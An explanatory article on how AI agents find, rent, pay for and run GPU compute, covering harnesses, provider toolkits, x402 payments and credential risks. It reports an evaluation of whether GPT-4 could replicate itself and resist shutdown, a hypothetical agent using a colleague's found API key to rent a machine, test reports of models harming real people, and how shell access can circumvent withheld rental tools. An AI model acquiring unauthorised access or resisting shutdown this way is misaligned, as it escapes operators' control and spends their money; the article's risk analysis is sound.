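# AI agents that rent and run their own computing power: how it works and what the risks are

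## What it means to give an AI agent computing power

An AI agent is an AI model, today almost always a large language model, inside a program that lets it use tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Since late 2024, companies that rent out computing hardware have published software that lets an agent find a machine, pay for it, start it and run programs on it. The operator, the person or organisation that starts the agent and grants it access, may approve each of those steps or none of them. The hardware is mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs, and the industry calls this kind of processing power "compute".

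A language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, carries out its actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic design. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model responds with text that names an action, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command on a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files), adds the result to the record of the session and sends the record back to the model, which writes its next action. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls this cycle "Ask → Act → Report".

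Because every action passes through the harness, the harness can also block actions. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. It gives the model seven tools, one of which requests GPUs. The harness holds the GPUs for the model and charges the time they are held to a budget, including time they sit idle while the model decides what to do next. It rejects any request whose worst-case cost exceeds the remaining budget.

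Renting a GPU means paying to use a machine in someone else's data centre. The customer gets a remote login to one machine, which providers call an instance or a pod, usually over an encrypted connection (SSH). Renting can require little commitment. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises machines from $0.43 an hour, with a one-hour minimum, no contract and about 90 seconds of set-up. The process suits an agent because it consists entirely of text and web requests, which a harness already handles.

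### Where the model, the harness and the workload run

When an agent rents a GPU, its model, its harness and the workload (the job it rented the machine for) can run in three different places, and in ordinary use they do. So renting the GPU does not move the agent onto it.

Hyperbolic, a San Francisco company, rents out GPUs that their owners would otherwise leave idle, Fortune (2024) reported. It supplies a harness that the user starts from a terminal, typically on their own computer. Sample code for Hyperbolic's tools connects this harness to GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers. The rented GPU is wherever its owner keeps it. When this agent "uses" the GPU, GPT-4 stays on OpenAI's servers and writes a command there, which the harness passes on to the rented machine to carry out.

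The *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the hardware on which agents run programs as a separate need from the "inference service" hardware that runs the trained language model. The two are also billed separately, in very different amounts. In *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents research how to train models further after their initial training, one campaign held GPUs for 3,086 hours, which comes to about $10,800 at a cloud price of roughly $3.50 an hour. Inference, or running the agents' own language models, made up only 9% of the total of about $11,800, partly because the agents spent most of the campaign waiting for jobs to finish.

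An open-weight model can run on the rented machine itself. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and if a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without asking. The chip maker AMD has a guide to setting up an agent called Hermes Agent this way. The user rents a machine with one of AMD's MI300X GPUs, loads an open model onto it, and opens a network port so that the agent's harness, which may run elsewhere, can reach the model.

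This matters when someone wants to stop the agent. In the GPT-4 example, if the GPU provider ends the rental, the workload stops but the agent keeps running and can look for another machine. If OpenAI closes the account, the agent stops, but whatever it started on the rented machine may keep running until someone shuts it down or the credit runs out. In AMD's example, ending the rental stops the model itself, but there is no developer's account to close, and anyone who has the weights can load them again on other hardware.

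### Four separate powers

An agent "having compute" can refer to four powers that an operator could grant separately: looking up machines, renting them, running commands on them and paying for them. The Hyperbolic toolkit's documentation describes a separate tool for each. The tool get_available_gpus lists available machines, rent_compute starts a rental, ssh_access connects to the rented machine so that the agent can run commands there, and link_wallet_address links a cryptocurrency wallet to the account that pays.

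An agent that can only look up machines cannot spend money or change anything. Renting a machine commits the operator's money, even if the agent never sees a card number or a wallet. The ability to pay goes further because it lets the agent add to the money available. On a prepaid service, an agent that can rent but not pay can spend only the credit that a person has already loaded.

Running commands is the broadest of the four, and people tend to grant it too readily. Pavan Madduri gives an example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *From supervised shells to purpose-built MCP tools*, from September 2026. He had given an agent a shell, which let it run any command on a machine, to inventory a computing cluster. His cloud credentials were read-only and he could see every command, but he still wrote that "the shell was much broader than the job." For his next project, he wrote a connector that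 only lets the agent read data about NVIDIA GPUs.

Many working systems grant some of these powers and withhold others. In *ASCEND* (2026), a set of tools for scientific computing, a researcher lets a commercial coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, work on remote clusters and GPU workstations. The agent has wide freedom to run commands, and it prepares jobs and makes limited repairs when they fail. It has very little freedom to acquire resources, because a person decides whether it can have more than the researcher first authorised.

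Commercial products often give an agent all of these powers together because the agent usually reaches a provider with an API key, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act on the account. The provider Runpod offers its functions to agents through an MCP server, a connector in a common format called the Model Context Protocol, and warns that this server "acts with the full permissions of the supplied API key." If an operator supplies an unrestricted key just so the agent can compare prices, the agent can also rent computing power.

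### From the GPT-4 tests to ready-made tools

The question of whether a model could get computing power came up before any product offered it. Ahead of GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, to test for what OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls power-seeking. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple harness that could run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account for a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. ARC found the model "ineffective" at this. The finding was preliminary because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not have the version OpenAI eventually released. Only the harness was in the cloud,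 so a "copy" could be another copy of the program calling the same model.

ARC's evaluation team, now a separate organisation called METR, published a fuller study at the end of that year. Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks. For two of the tasks, the agent received an Amazon cloud account. In one, it had to configure a rented server and run an open model called GPT-J on it. In the other, which was among the hardest in the set, it had to download a model and retrain it to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest of the twelve. Kinniment and colleagues thought this result might not hold, partly because people might build tools and plugins that make online services easier for models to use.

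OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a similar test, in which GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials on tasks that included loading an open model through a Microsoft cloud account, though it completed some of the intermediate steps. These scores don't describe the models of 2026.

The plugins came soon afterwards. Hyperbolic opened its GPU marketplace on December 10, 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hyperbolic launches cloud-hosted GPU marketplace after raising $12M in funding* (2024), and launched its toolkit for agents on December 23, according to a list of articles on its blog. In the launch post, Hyperbolic claimed to have made "the first AI agent capable of independently acquiring and managing its own computational resources". It said the agent could choose a GPU, pay for it in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency and log in "without human intervention".

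The claim comes from the seller, and the post contains no test results. It lists validating blockchains among the things agents "can now" do, but ends by offering $2,000 to whoever builds the feature that would let an agent run a validator. Whether agents can retrain themselves, as the post promises, depends on which model they use. With an open model such as Llama 3.1, which the post mentions, this is at least conceivable. An agent running on GPT-4 does not have the model's weights, so it cannot load them onto a rented GPU. In another post, from January 2025, Hyperbolic wrote that agents on its platform were already earning revenue, but named none and gave no figures. The word "first" is also doubtful, because researchers had given agents cloud accounts more than a year earlier. The new part seems to be that a GPU seller had packaged the search, payment, rental and login as ready-made tools,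 so an operator no longer had to rely on the model to work out how to use a cloud provider's website.

The tools then spread beyond one start-up. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, includes actions for renting and ending Hyperbolic machines in its own agent toolkit. In March 2026 Google released a connector for Colab, its service for running code in online notebooks. According to *Announcing the Colab MCP Server* (Mew, 2026), the connector lets any compatible agent on a user's own computer write and run code in Google's cloud. It does not let the agent rent computing power. In the same month, *EigenCloud Launches AgentKit Beta for Autonomous AI Agents With Crypto Wallets* (Hisokawa, 2026) reported on a toolkit for agents that hold cryptocurrency and pay their own computing costs. NVIDIA offers a connector for its Run:ai software that lets administrators have an assistant change quotas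 and settings across a whole GPU cluster.

In November 2026, Runpod (2026), one of the "neoclouds" whose main business is renting out GPUs, announced that agents issue more than half of all the commands it receives through its command-line program. This is the best indication of actual use, but Runpod has an interest in the result and did not explain how it tells agents from people. Counting commands also overstates how much agents rent, since an agent that checks on a machine every minute issues many commands without renting anything. Still, the figure covers paying customers doing ordinary work, which none of the tests from 2023 and 2024 did.

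### Three sources of harm

Things can go wrong with such an agent because the operator makes a mistake, someone sets out to do harm, or the agent does something nobody authorised.

Operator error is probably the most common problem, though nobody appears to have counted. For example, a developer leaves an agent running overnight with several rented GPUs and pays for hours in which they did nothing useful. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured this waste on a simulated GPU that replays recorded runs. Without help, agents used 52% of their GPU time for work the answer needed and 22% for work it didn't need, and left the GPUs idle for the remaining 26%. Telling the agent to hurry, or to keep every GPU busy, did not fix the problem, but a better harness removed over 80% of the extra time. The operator chooses the harness, so it seems fair to blame the operator for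 the wasted money too.

In deliberate misuse, an operator uses a working agent to do harm. For example, a fraudster might have an agent rent a server and put up a fake bank login page. Making the agent more reliable would only help the fraudster.

An action is unauthorised if neither the operator's instructions nor the permissions behind them cover it. For example, an agent told to finish a training run by morning might find a colleague's API key in a shared folder and use it to rent a second machine. Models have overstepped in comparable ways in tests. In August 2026, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen two leading models direct potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations during its own testing.

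This category is separate from operator error because the two call for different precautions. An operator who forgot to set a spending cap knows to set one next time, but one whose agent picked up a stranger's key may have had no reason to expect it. Newport would object to the distinction. He considers it "spectacularly negligent" to put hacking tools in a harness and let it run for days with nobody watching, so he sees the supposedly rogue agent as a case of operator error. He is right that somebody granted the access each time, and some incidents will fit both categories.

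## How an agent finds, rents and uses a GPU

Before an agent can rent anything from Hyperbolic, its operator has to open an account, copy the account's API key into the harness's settings, and add the public half of an SSH key to the account so that the agent can log in to machines later. Hyperbolic's toolkit gives the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a description, a list of arguments, and a function, which is a short piece of code. The model reads the name, description and arguments. When the model names a tool, the harness runs its function, which in most cases adds the API key to a web request and sends the request to Hyperbolic.

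A fixed script could make the same calls without AI, and Hyperbolic's documentation includes several such scripts. With an agent, the model makes the choices that a programmer would otherwise write into the script. For example, one of Hyperbolic's sample requests is "Rent me the cheapest 4 GPU instance available", and the model has to work out which machine to rent.

### One rental, call by call

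The table shows the main calls in the order an agent would normally make them, following Hyperbolic's documentation.

| Call | What goes in | What comes back | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_available_gpus | Nothing | A text list of machines, with cluster, node, GPU model, number of free GPUs and hourly price per GPU | Which machine suits the job |
| rent_compute | Cluster name, node name, number of GPUs | An instance ID, the status "starting" and a login command | How many GPUs to take |
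| get_gpu_status | Nothing | Status, price and login command for every instance on the account | Whether to wait or go on |
| ssh_connect | Host address, username, password or key file, port | A message that the connection succeeded | Which machine to log in to |
| remote_shell | One command | Whatever the command prints, including errors | What to run next, and whether the last command worked |
| terminate_compute | Instance ID | A confirmation | Whether the job is finished and what to save first |
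| get_spend_history | Nothing | Length and cost of each rental, and the total | Whether the cost is what it expected |

The list of machines doesn't show how much memory each GPU has, so the agent must already have that information (an H100, for example, has 80 GB). The agent can't narrow the search either, because the function always retrieves every machine and then removes those that other customers have reserved. Coinbase's toolkit, which rents the same machines, adds a search by GPU model, and Runpod's can filter by minimum memory.

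To rent, the model has to copy the cluster and node names exactly from the list. It gets an error if it invents a name, asks for more GPUs than the machine has free, or doesn't have enough credit. The function itself checks only that none of the three fields is empty. It has no field for a maximum price or an end time, so an agent told to stay under $10 has to calculate the cost itself and remember to end the rental.

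Hyperbolic estimates that a machine takes 30 to 60 seconds to start, and it advises checking the status every 5 to 10 seconds. The list of machines converts prices into dollars, but the status call returns them in cents. In the documentation's sample output, the same H100 costs "$5.00/hour" in the list but has a price of 500 in the status call, with the currency marked as USD. A capable model would probably notice the discrepancy, but a careless one could conclude that it was spending $500 an hour.

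Once the machine is running, the agent logs in and starts sending commands. Hyperbolic notes that each command runs independently, so if one command moves into a folder, the next starts outside it. Hyperbolic seems to have overlooked this in one of its own examples, which downloads a project, enters the project's folder to install what it needs, and then starts the training script from outside the folder, where the script would not be. An agent can recover from this kind of mistake by reading the error message and trying again, whereas a fixed script would carry on to the next line.

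The connection may time out before a long command finishes, so the documentation suggests running such commands in the background and writing their output to a file. Until the agent reads that file, nobody knows whether the training is still working.

Terminating a machine is irreversible. It immediately stops the billing, cuts off the login and erases everything on the machine. Hyperbolic's most complete example rents two H100s, trains a model on them and terminates the machine in the next step, without copying the trained model anywhere. Unless the training script uploads its own results, the customer pays for the training and loses the model. Another sample script terminates every instance on the account. That's a reasonable way to clean up if only one agent uses the account, but if two colleagues share it, the script also ends the other person's work.

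One call returns a bill that lists each rental's GPU model, number of GPUs, length in seconds and cost. In the sample bill, two H100s for an hour cost $10 and four A100s for two hours cost $28. Another call returns the remaining credit. Neither call limits spending, and an agent can rent GPUs without making either one.

### A worked example: fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose an operator asks an agent to fine-tune an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights) on the operator's documents. The agent first has to work out how much GPU memory the job needs, because the job will crash if it runs out of memory.

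Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. A common method keeps five numbers in memory for each one: the parameter itself (2 bytes), the gradient that indicates how to change it (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the parameter (4 bytes), and two running averages of past gradients (4 bytes each). That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for 7 billion parameters. Intermediate results of the calculation take up additional memory, depending on how much text the program processes at once.

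A low-rank adapter needs far less memory. The original parameters stay fixed, and the program trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust what the model does. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each containing four large square tables of numbers that are 4,096 on a side. For each table, the adapter trains two thin strips, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the table. The two strips have 131,072 numbers between them, compared with about 16.8 million in the table. Across all 128 tables, that makes about 16.8 million numbers to train, the same as in one full table. At 16 bytes each, they take up about 0.27 GB. The fixed parameters need 2 bytes each, or 14 GB in all, so the total is about 14.3 GB plus the intermediate results.

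Next, the agent compares these figures with what is for rent. In November 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed an A100 at $2.09 an hour, but one card's 80 GB of memory is too little for full fine-tuning. Two A100s have 160 GB, but the training program has to split the job across them. A single H200 has 141 GB and cost $5.29 an hour. For the adapter, a 24 GB card might be enough, but the agent should notice that an A40 with 48 GB cost $0.59 an hour, less than the $0.89 for an RTX 4090 with 24 GB.

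The length of the job depends on the amount of text. Assume 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and three passes through them, which makes 30 million tokens. Full fine-tuning takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training an adapter takes roughly four. Assume also that each GPU reaches about 40% of its rated speed, which is 400 trillion operations a second for the H200, 125 trillion for each A100 and 60 trillion for the A40. With half an hour added for downloading the model and saving the result, the estimates are:

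| Job | Machine | Memory needed | Memory available | Price per hour | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | One H200 | 112 GB | 141 GB | $5.29 | 1.4 | $7.27 |
| Full fine-tuning | Two A100s | 112 GB | 160 GB | $4.18 | 1.9 | $7.94 |
| Adapter | One A40 | 14.3 GB | 48 GB | $0.59 | 4.4 | $2.59 |

The speeds are assumptions, and a real run could easily take twice as long. At these speeds, the H200 costs slightly less for the whole job than the two A100s despite its higher hourly price, so an agent that chose the lowest hourly price would pay slightly more overall. Forgetting to terminate the machine would cost far more, since an H200 left running for 60 hours over a weekend adds $317 to a $7 job.

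Prices also change too fast for the model to rely on prices from its training data. H200 rental prices had risen 160% since the start of 2026, and H100 prices 35%, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. An estimate based on January's H200 price would be less than half the actual price. Runpod's price is not unusual for a neocloud. Its competitor Nebius raised its H200 price from $4.50 to $5.40 an hour on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

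Shopping around can save money, though it's hard to say how much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures come from different data, so the gap is not simply a discount. Runpod also rents out the H200 from $3.59 an hour on a cheaper tier called Community Cloud, which would cut the cost of the full fine-tuning job to about $5. An agent connected only to Hyperbolic would not see any of these offers.

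### Why shell access is the widest power

Hyperbolic's rent_compute function sends the same kind of request to the same web address, whatever the model writes in its three fields. Someone reviewing the toolkit can therefore work out in advance that the worst outcome is renting an expensive machine that nobody wanted.

The remote_shell tool takes one argument, a command, which Hyperbolic says "can be any valid Linux shell command." What the tool can do therefore depends on the machine and on what its network allows. Commands can also add new programs to the machine. The documentation's examples download code from GitHub, install software with administrator rights and start background jobs that keep running after the agent disconnects. An operator may want the agent to run only one training script, but the agent could use the same tool to run a web server or a password cracker.

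A shell can also replace the other tools. Renting a machine takes only a web request with an API key, which any ordinary Linux machine can send. If an operator removes rent_compute but leaves the agent a shell on a computer where the key is stored, the agent can still rent machines.

In Hyperbolic's basic set-up, the key stays on the computer that runs the harness, so a shell on the rented machine can't read it. Moving the harness to the rented machine removes that protection. Runpod says that running Claude Code inside a pod is popular, and explains how to connect it to Runpod's tools from there. The key then has to be on the pod, where the agent's shell can probably read it.

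Hyperbolic's login tool, ssh_connect, accepts any host address, and the published code doesn't check that the machine is one of Hyperbolic's. An agent with both ssh_connect and remote_shell can therefore run commands on any server that accepts its key or password. Coinbase's login module is stricter in one respect, because it doesn't connect to a server whose identity it doesn't recognise.

An agent may not need its own key or password. Duke University has set up connections for agents on its computing cluster that reuse a session someone has already logged in to. Duke tells users to restrict access to the folder that holds the live connection, because anyone who can reach it "inherits the connection" without presenting a credential.

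Agents need a shell to be useful for open-ended work, because a training job can fail in hundreds of ways and nobody can write a separate tool for each repair. That's why most of these products provide a shell or assume that the agent already has one. The case for a shell is weaker for routine jobs, where the operator knows beforehand which program will run.

Removing the shell doesn't always narrow an agent's access, though. Some rental tools let the agent choose a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Runpod's tool for deploying a service, for example, takes the name of an image. An agent that can choose any public image can run almost any program without typing a command. An operator who wants to know how much a tool allows should therefore check whether any of its arguments can carry a program. Hyperbolic's rent_compute has no such argument. Coinbase's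 code includes an optional image field in the request it sends to Hyperbolic, but the agent can set only the cluster, the node and the number of GPUs.

### Other ways to connect an agent to a GPU

Hyperbolic's toolkit is code that a programmer builds into a harness. This takes some work, but it makes it easy for the operator to leave tools out, because the agent has only those the programmer loads. Coinbase makes this easier by keeping rentals and SSH in separate modules. *Hyperbolic Plugin*, written for a different agent framework called Eliza, lists renting and terminating machines among its features, but not running commands. An agent with only that plugin could start a machine and run up a bill, but it couldn't use the machine.

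An MCP server offers similar functions to any compatible agent, without new code for each one. Hyperbolic's server has tools for finding, renting and terminating machines, according to the directory Glama. Runpod's is much larger, with about fifty tools that also cover storage, logs and bills. If a user asks which GPUs have at least 48 GB of memory, the agent calls list-gpu-types with that filter and gets current prices and availability. To rent one, it then calls create-pod with a GPU type, a disk size and a starting image.

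Runpod designed some of these tools to account for mistakes that models make. If the agent doesn't specify a GPU, create-pod returns an error instead of renting a machine without one. The tools that return lists cap their length, so a large account doesn't fill up the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Each tool is also labeled as read-only or destructive, and some harnesses use the label to decide when to ask a person for confirmation.

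Runpod's announcement of the MCP server doesn't mention a tool for running commands on a pod. Coding agents rarely need one, because they can run commands on the user's computer and log in to the pod from there. An operator who looks only at the server's list of tools would therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. In *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes one of its own. The skill covers which GPU to choose for a model of a given size and when to train an adapter instead of the whole model, as in the worked example above. The agent then submits the job to a cloud GPU, follows its progress and, in a step missing from Hyperbolic's example, uploads the finished model.

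Skills can also include instructions on what not to do. Duke University's instructions describe an error that appears when a folder is missing on the user's own computer. They give the command that fixes it and tell the agent not to retry or start a job on the cluster. Without these instructions, an agent might well keep trying to connect, or start a job that wouldn't fix the problem.

Runpod published a library of 35 skills in November 2026. Its chief executive, Zhen Lu, argued that most agents "work from memory" and don't learn to run a job correctly just by having access to a provider's functions. This is plausible, given how fast prices alone have changed. Runpod also reported testing its skills on live machines, but the announcement gives no success rates with or without them.

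Instructions don't give an agent access by themselves, but it can gain access by following them. The first time a task needs Runpod's command-line program, for example to log in to a machine or transfer files, an agent following Runpod's skills installs the program and asks for an API key. An operator who at first only let the agent list a few services may end up handing over a key in the middle of a task, when it's tempting to say yes.

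An agent with a shell on the operator's computer can also use the command-line program directly. It types the same commands as a person would, so the provider doesn't have to build anything new. This is probably the simplest method, but it's also the hardest to restrict, because the agent can combine the rental commands with everything else on the computer.

Companies and universities that own their GPUs usually share them through a scheduler, software that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. An agent on such a system submits a job instead of renting a GPU. Soper and Kolasani's *NVIDIA Run:ai Agent Simplifies GPU Provisioning, Job Management, and Troubleshooting* describes an agent for NVIDIA's Run:ai scheduler. In their example, a user asks for a training job with one GPU in a project called project-01. The agent fills in the settings, and the scheduler finds a machine. Each project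 has a quota of GPUs, and the agent can do only what its login permits.

These limits depend on the agent's login, because a quota doesn't limit an agent whose login lets it create more quota. In another of the examples, a user asks the agent to create a new project with a quota of four GPUs, and it does.

The same article includes a sample report in which the agent draws a poor conclusion from its data. The report covers two runs that lasted about 32 and a half hours on average and both failed. The agent advises the user to "expect training jobs to take approximately 32-34 hours", but neither job finished, so their running times aren't a sound basis for estimating how long a job will take or for planning a budget.

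### How much agents use these tools

Runpod announced in November that agents issue more than half of its command-line commands. The announcement didn't define an agent, but Runpod's *Developers need AI agent infrastructure now* (2026), published in August, counts traffic as an agent's if it arrives through the MCP server or carries a tag identifying an agent. By this measure, agents had already passed half of command-line traffic in the week of August 17, a little over two months after the MCP server came out.

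Under this definition, an agent whose commands carry no tag would presumably count as a person, which would make the share too low. But the figure leaves out Runpod's website, where people can rent machines by clicking, so the agents' share of all activity on Runpod is probably lower. It's also unclear whether the share grew between August and November, because the figure for both months is only "more than half".

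More importantly, the figure doesn't measure how many GPU-hours agents rented, how much they spent, or how often a person had already chosen the machine and only asked the agent to start it. Someone who types "start an A100" into a coding agent adds as much to the agents' share as someone who leaves an agent to plan its own experiments overnight.

Other evidence supports this but is no more precise. Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* page showed 34,575 installs of Hugging Face's skills for Claude Code. They are free to install, and training is only one of the eight skills in the package, so the number of people who have trained a model this way could be far smaller. Runpod's November announcement names one customer, Open Source Films, whose agents add computing power as its film-making software needs it. The company says this has increased its output roughly tenfold, but it supplied that estimate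 for a press release.

The most systematic data comes from the payments company Brex, published in 105.5 The Dove's *The 25 fastest-growing software vendors in fall 2026, according to Brex data* (2026). Among Brex customers that pay for GPUs, the share that also pay for sandboxes (isolated machines where agents can run code) or code-testing services rose from 12% in 2024 to 29% so far in 2026. Of the companies that bought a coding agent for the first time, 3.3% started paying for one of these services within six months, about 16 times the 0.2% rate among similar companies that hadn't bought an agent.

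Brex's data covers payments, so it's better evidence than installs or press releases. But most of these machines have no GPU, because an agent needs one only for jobs such as training or running a model. The data also counts companies that pay, and doesn't show whether an agent rented a machine on its own or an employee signed up for the service and connected the agent later.

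## Accounts, payment and identity

Before accepting an agent's order, a GPU provider usually requires an account to charge, a credential that ties the order to that account, and money. A person does most of this setup. At Hyperbolic, the operator opens an account, copies its API key into the agent's harness, and makes a required deposit (the company suggests starting with $25). Hyperbolic then charges the account for every machine the agent rents.

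Many people protect their SSH key with a password, so that a thief who copies the file can't use it. Hyperbolic's connector can't handle password-protected keys, so the customer has to use a key without one.

### Ways to give an agent access

An API key usually works until somebody cancels it. With OAuth, the system behind most "sign in with Google" buttons, the user signs in through a browser and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The provider then gives the harness a temporary token that carries only those permissions. API keys can have scopes too. For example, io.net, a marketplace for GPUs from many owners, tells customers to create a key with scopes for its cloud service.

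A cryptocurrency wallet has no sign-in. Anyone who knows its secret key can send the money in it. Prepaid credit affects how much a thief can spend with a stolen credential.

| Means of access | Who can cancel it | How fast | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The account holder or the provider | Usually at once, after somebody notices the theft | Anything the key allows, often including renting machines |
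| Browser sign-in (OAuth) | The account holder or the provider | At once, or when the current token expires, often within hours | Only what the user approved, but for longer if the thief also has the token that renews access |
| Prepaid credit | The provider can freeze it | At once | Spend the balance, and more if the account reloads automatically |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Nobody can cancel the secret key, though the issuer of a token may be able to freeze it | The owner has to move the money before the thief does | Take the whole balance and spend it on anything |

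A thief can take only what is in a wallet, so an operator who puts in $20 can lose at most $20. A stolen API key can cost far more if the provider bills the account afterwards or keeps charging a card. According to io.net's *What payment methods does io.net accept?*, customers can have their account reload automatically whenever the balance falls below $50, and a single card payment can be as large as $10,000. Automatic reloading is convenient for an agent that works overnight, but it removes the limit on losses that is the main protection of prepaid credit.

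The key is also at risk if the model can read it, because the model could repeat it in a log or give it to someone who tricks it. io.net's guide *Agent Cloud* describes two ways to send the key. The harness can add it to every request, or it can be an argument in each tool call. io.net intends the second method for applications with many users, where ordinary code can fill in the argument. If the model fills it in instead, the key has to be in the text the model reads.

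*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes keeping API keys in a vault outside the model's reach. The model writes an order without the key, and separate software adds the key before sending the order. This keeps the key secret but doesn't prevent bad orders. If the model orders eight GPUs when it needs one, the software still adds the key and sends the order.

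### A payment with no person involved

An agent can also pay for computing power in the middle of a task. The most widely used system for this is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a response code that has been in web standards since the 1990s but that websites hardly ever used. On io.net, an agent can use x402 to add credit to an existing account.

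Suppose an agent wants a machine that costs $10 for the period it needs, and the account has $6.30 left. The rental then goes as follows:

1. The agent calls the tool vmaas_deploy_vm, specifying the hardware, the location and the number of hours. The harness adds the API key.
2. io.net finds that the account is $3.70 short. Instead of an error, the tool returns the status "payment_required" with an amount, a token, a network and an address to pay. The amount includes the payment company's fee, which in this example brings it to $3.82.
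3. The agent has its wallet send 3.82 USDC to that address. USDC is a token whose issuer exchanges it for dollars one to one, and the transfer takes place on Solana, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly).
4. io.net matches the transfer to the amount it asked for and adds the credit to the account.
5. The agent sends its original request again, and io.net starts the machine.

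The agent has to pay the exact amount io.net gives, which is in millionths of a dollar, so 3.82 USDC appears as 3820000. If the agent sends 4 USDC to be safe, it gets no credit and no machine, and somebody has to ask io.net's support staff for a refund. The minimum payment is $1, so an agent whose account is 30 cents short has to pay $1, and the rest stays in the account.

The agent also has to use the payment address in the latest response, never one from an earlier call, so it pays whoever controls that response. If an operator connected the agent to a fake copy of io.net's server, the agent would send the money to whoever ran the fake server, and no bank could reverse the transfer.

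In the standard version of x402, the buyer signs a payment authorisation and attaches it to the second request. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and the buyer's balance, then moves the money on the blockchain. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, point out that the seller can start work after the check but before the money moves. They found several flaws that let buyers get more than they paid for, and reported them to the companies concerned. Such flaws are a particular risk for sellers of computing power, because they can't take back GPU time they have already provided. io.net's version seems to avoid the gap between check and payment by adding the credit before the agent repeats the request.

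None of the five steps needs a person, but someone first has to open the io.net account, create the key and put the first USDC in the wallet. The fully automatic rentals in Hyperbolic's launch post also need a person to set them up, because the list of steps starts with the agent looking up GPUs, when the customer already has an account. An agent with a browser and an email address might be able to sign up by itself, but both companies' instructions are written for a person.

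A person may also have to step in later. io.net's agent can add credit only when the balance is too low for a request, so it cannot directly top up the account while a pay-as-you-go machine is running. An agent with a shell could presumably run io.net's command for adding credit by card, but some international cards require an extra security check, and the bank may ask the cardholder to confirm the payment.

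Operators can also choose to have a person approve payments. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* describes a version of x402 in which the harness can ask someone to confirm each one. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), Cloudflare has also announced its own wallets for agents, with spending controls that cover single payments but not a series of them.

Agents still spend very little through x402. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracking company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, totalling about $52.7 million, or 26 cents each on average. About half of the money went to the payer's own address or fitted other patterns that didn't look like ordinary trade. Hodge estimated that agents spent between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million.

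The range is wide because the public record doesn't show whether an agent or a simple script made a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment on the blockchain looks the same as any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of authorisation. Hodge looked for payers whose amounts varied, which would miss an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price.

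Hodge estimates that agents now move about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. At Runpod's November price of $5.29 an hour, $11,000 would rent fewer than three H200 GPUs around the clock for a month. Hodge counted only payments through known facilitators, so the estimate may miss io.net's top-ups, which the agent sends as ordinary transfers.

### What providers check about their customers

Hyperbolic's set-up steps don't include submitting an identity document. io.net accepts cards and USDC, with no monthly minimum. It also lets customers who spend at least $5,000 a month pay by invoice within 30 days. It presumably checks those customers more closely, since it is in effect lending them money.

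Banks normally identify cardholders when they open an account. If police investigate a machine that was rented with a card, they can ask the bank for the cardholder's name, but this won't identify the renter if the card was stolen. A crypto wallet doesn't have a name attached to it. The exchange that sold the USDC may know who bought it, but the tokens can pass through many wallets before they reach the GPU provider.

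io.net's own publicity makes its service sound more open than it is. In a press release that appeared as The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), the company said that agents could get GPUs "without human intervention". BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026) went further, claiming that agents could authenticate without OAuth, customer identification or "enterprise onboarding". But io.net's instructions still require an API key from a customer's account. It may well be true that nobody has to show a passport, but somebody does have to sign up.

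Some sellers claim that an agent needs only a wallet to buy from them. NodeOps says in *CreateOS MPP (Machine Payments)* that an agent can pay for cloud deployment with no account or API key, and that "the on-chain payment is the access control." GPU-Bridge makes a similar offer for calls to AI models, but these give the agent a model's output, not a machine on which to run its own programs. Neither seller's claim establishes that an agent can rent a GPU and get a shell on it with only a wallet.

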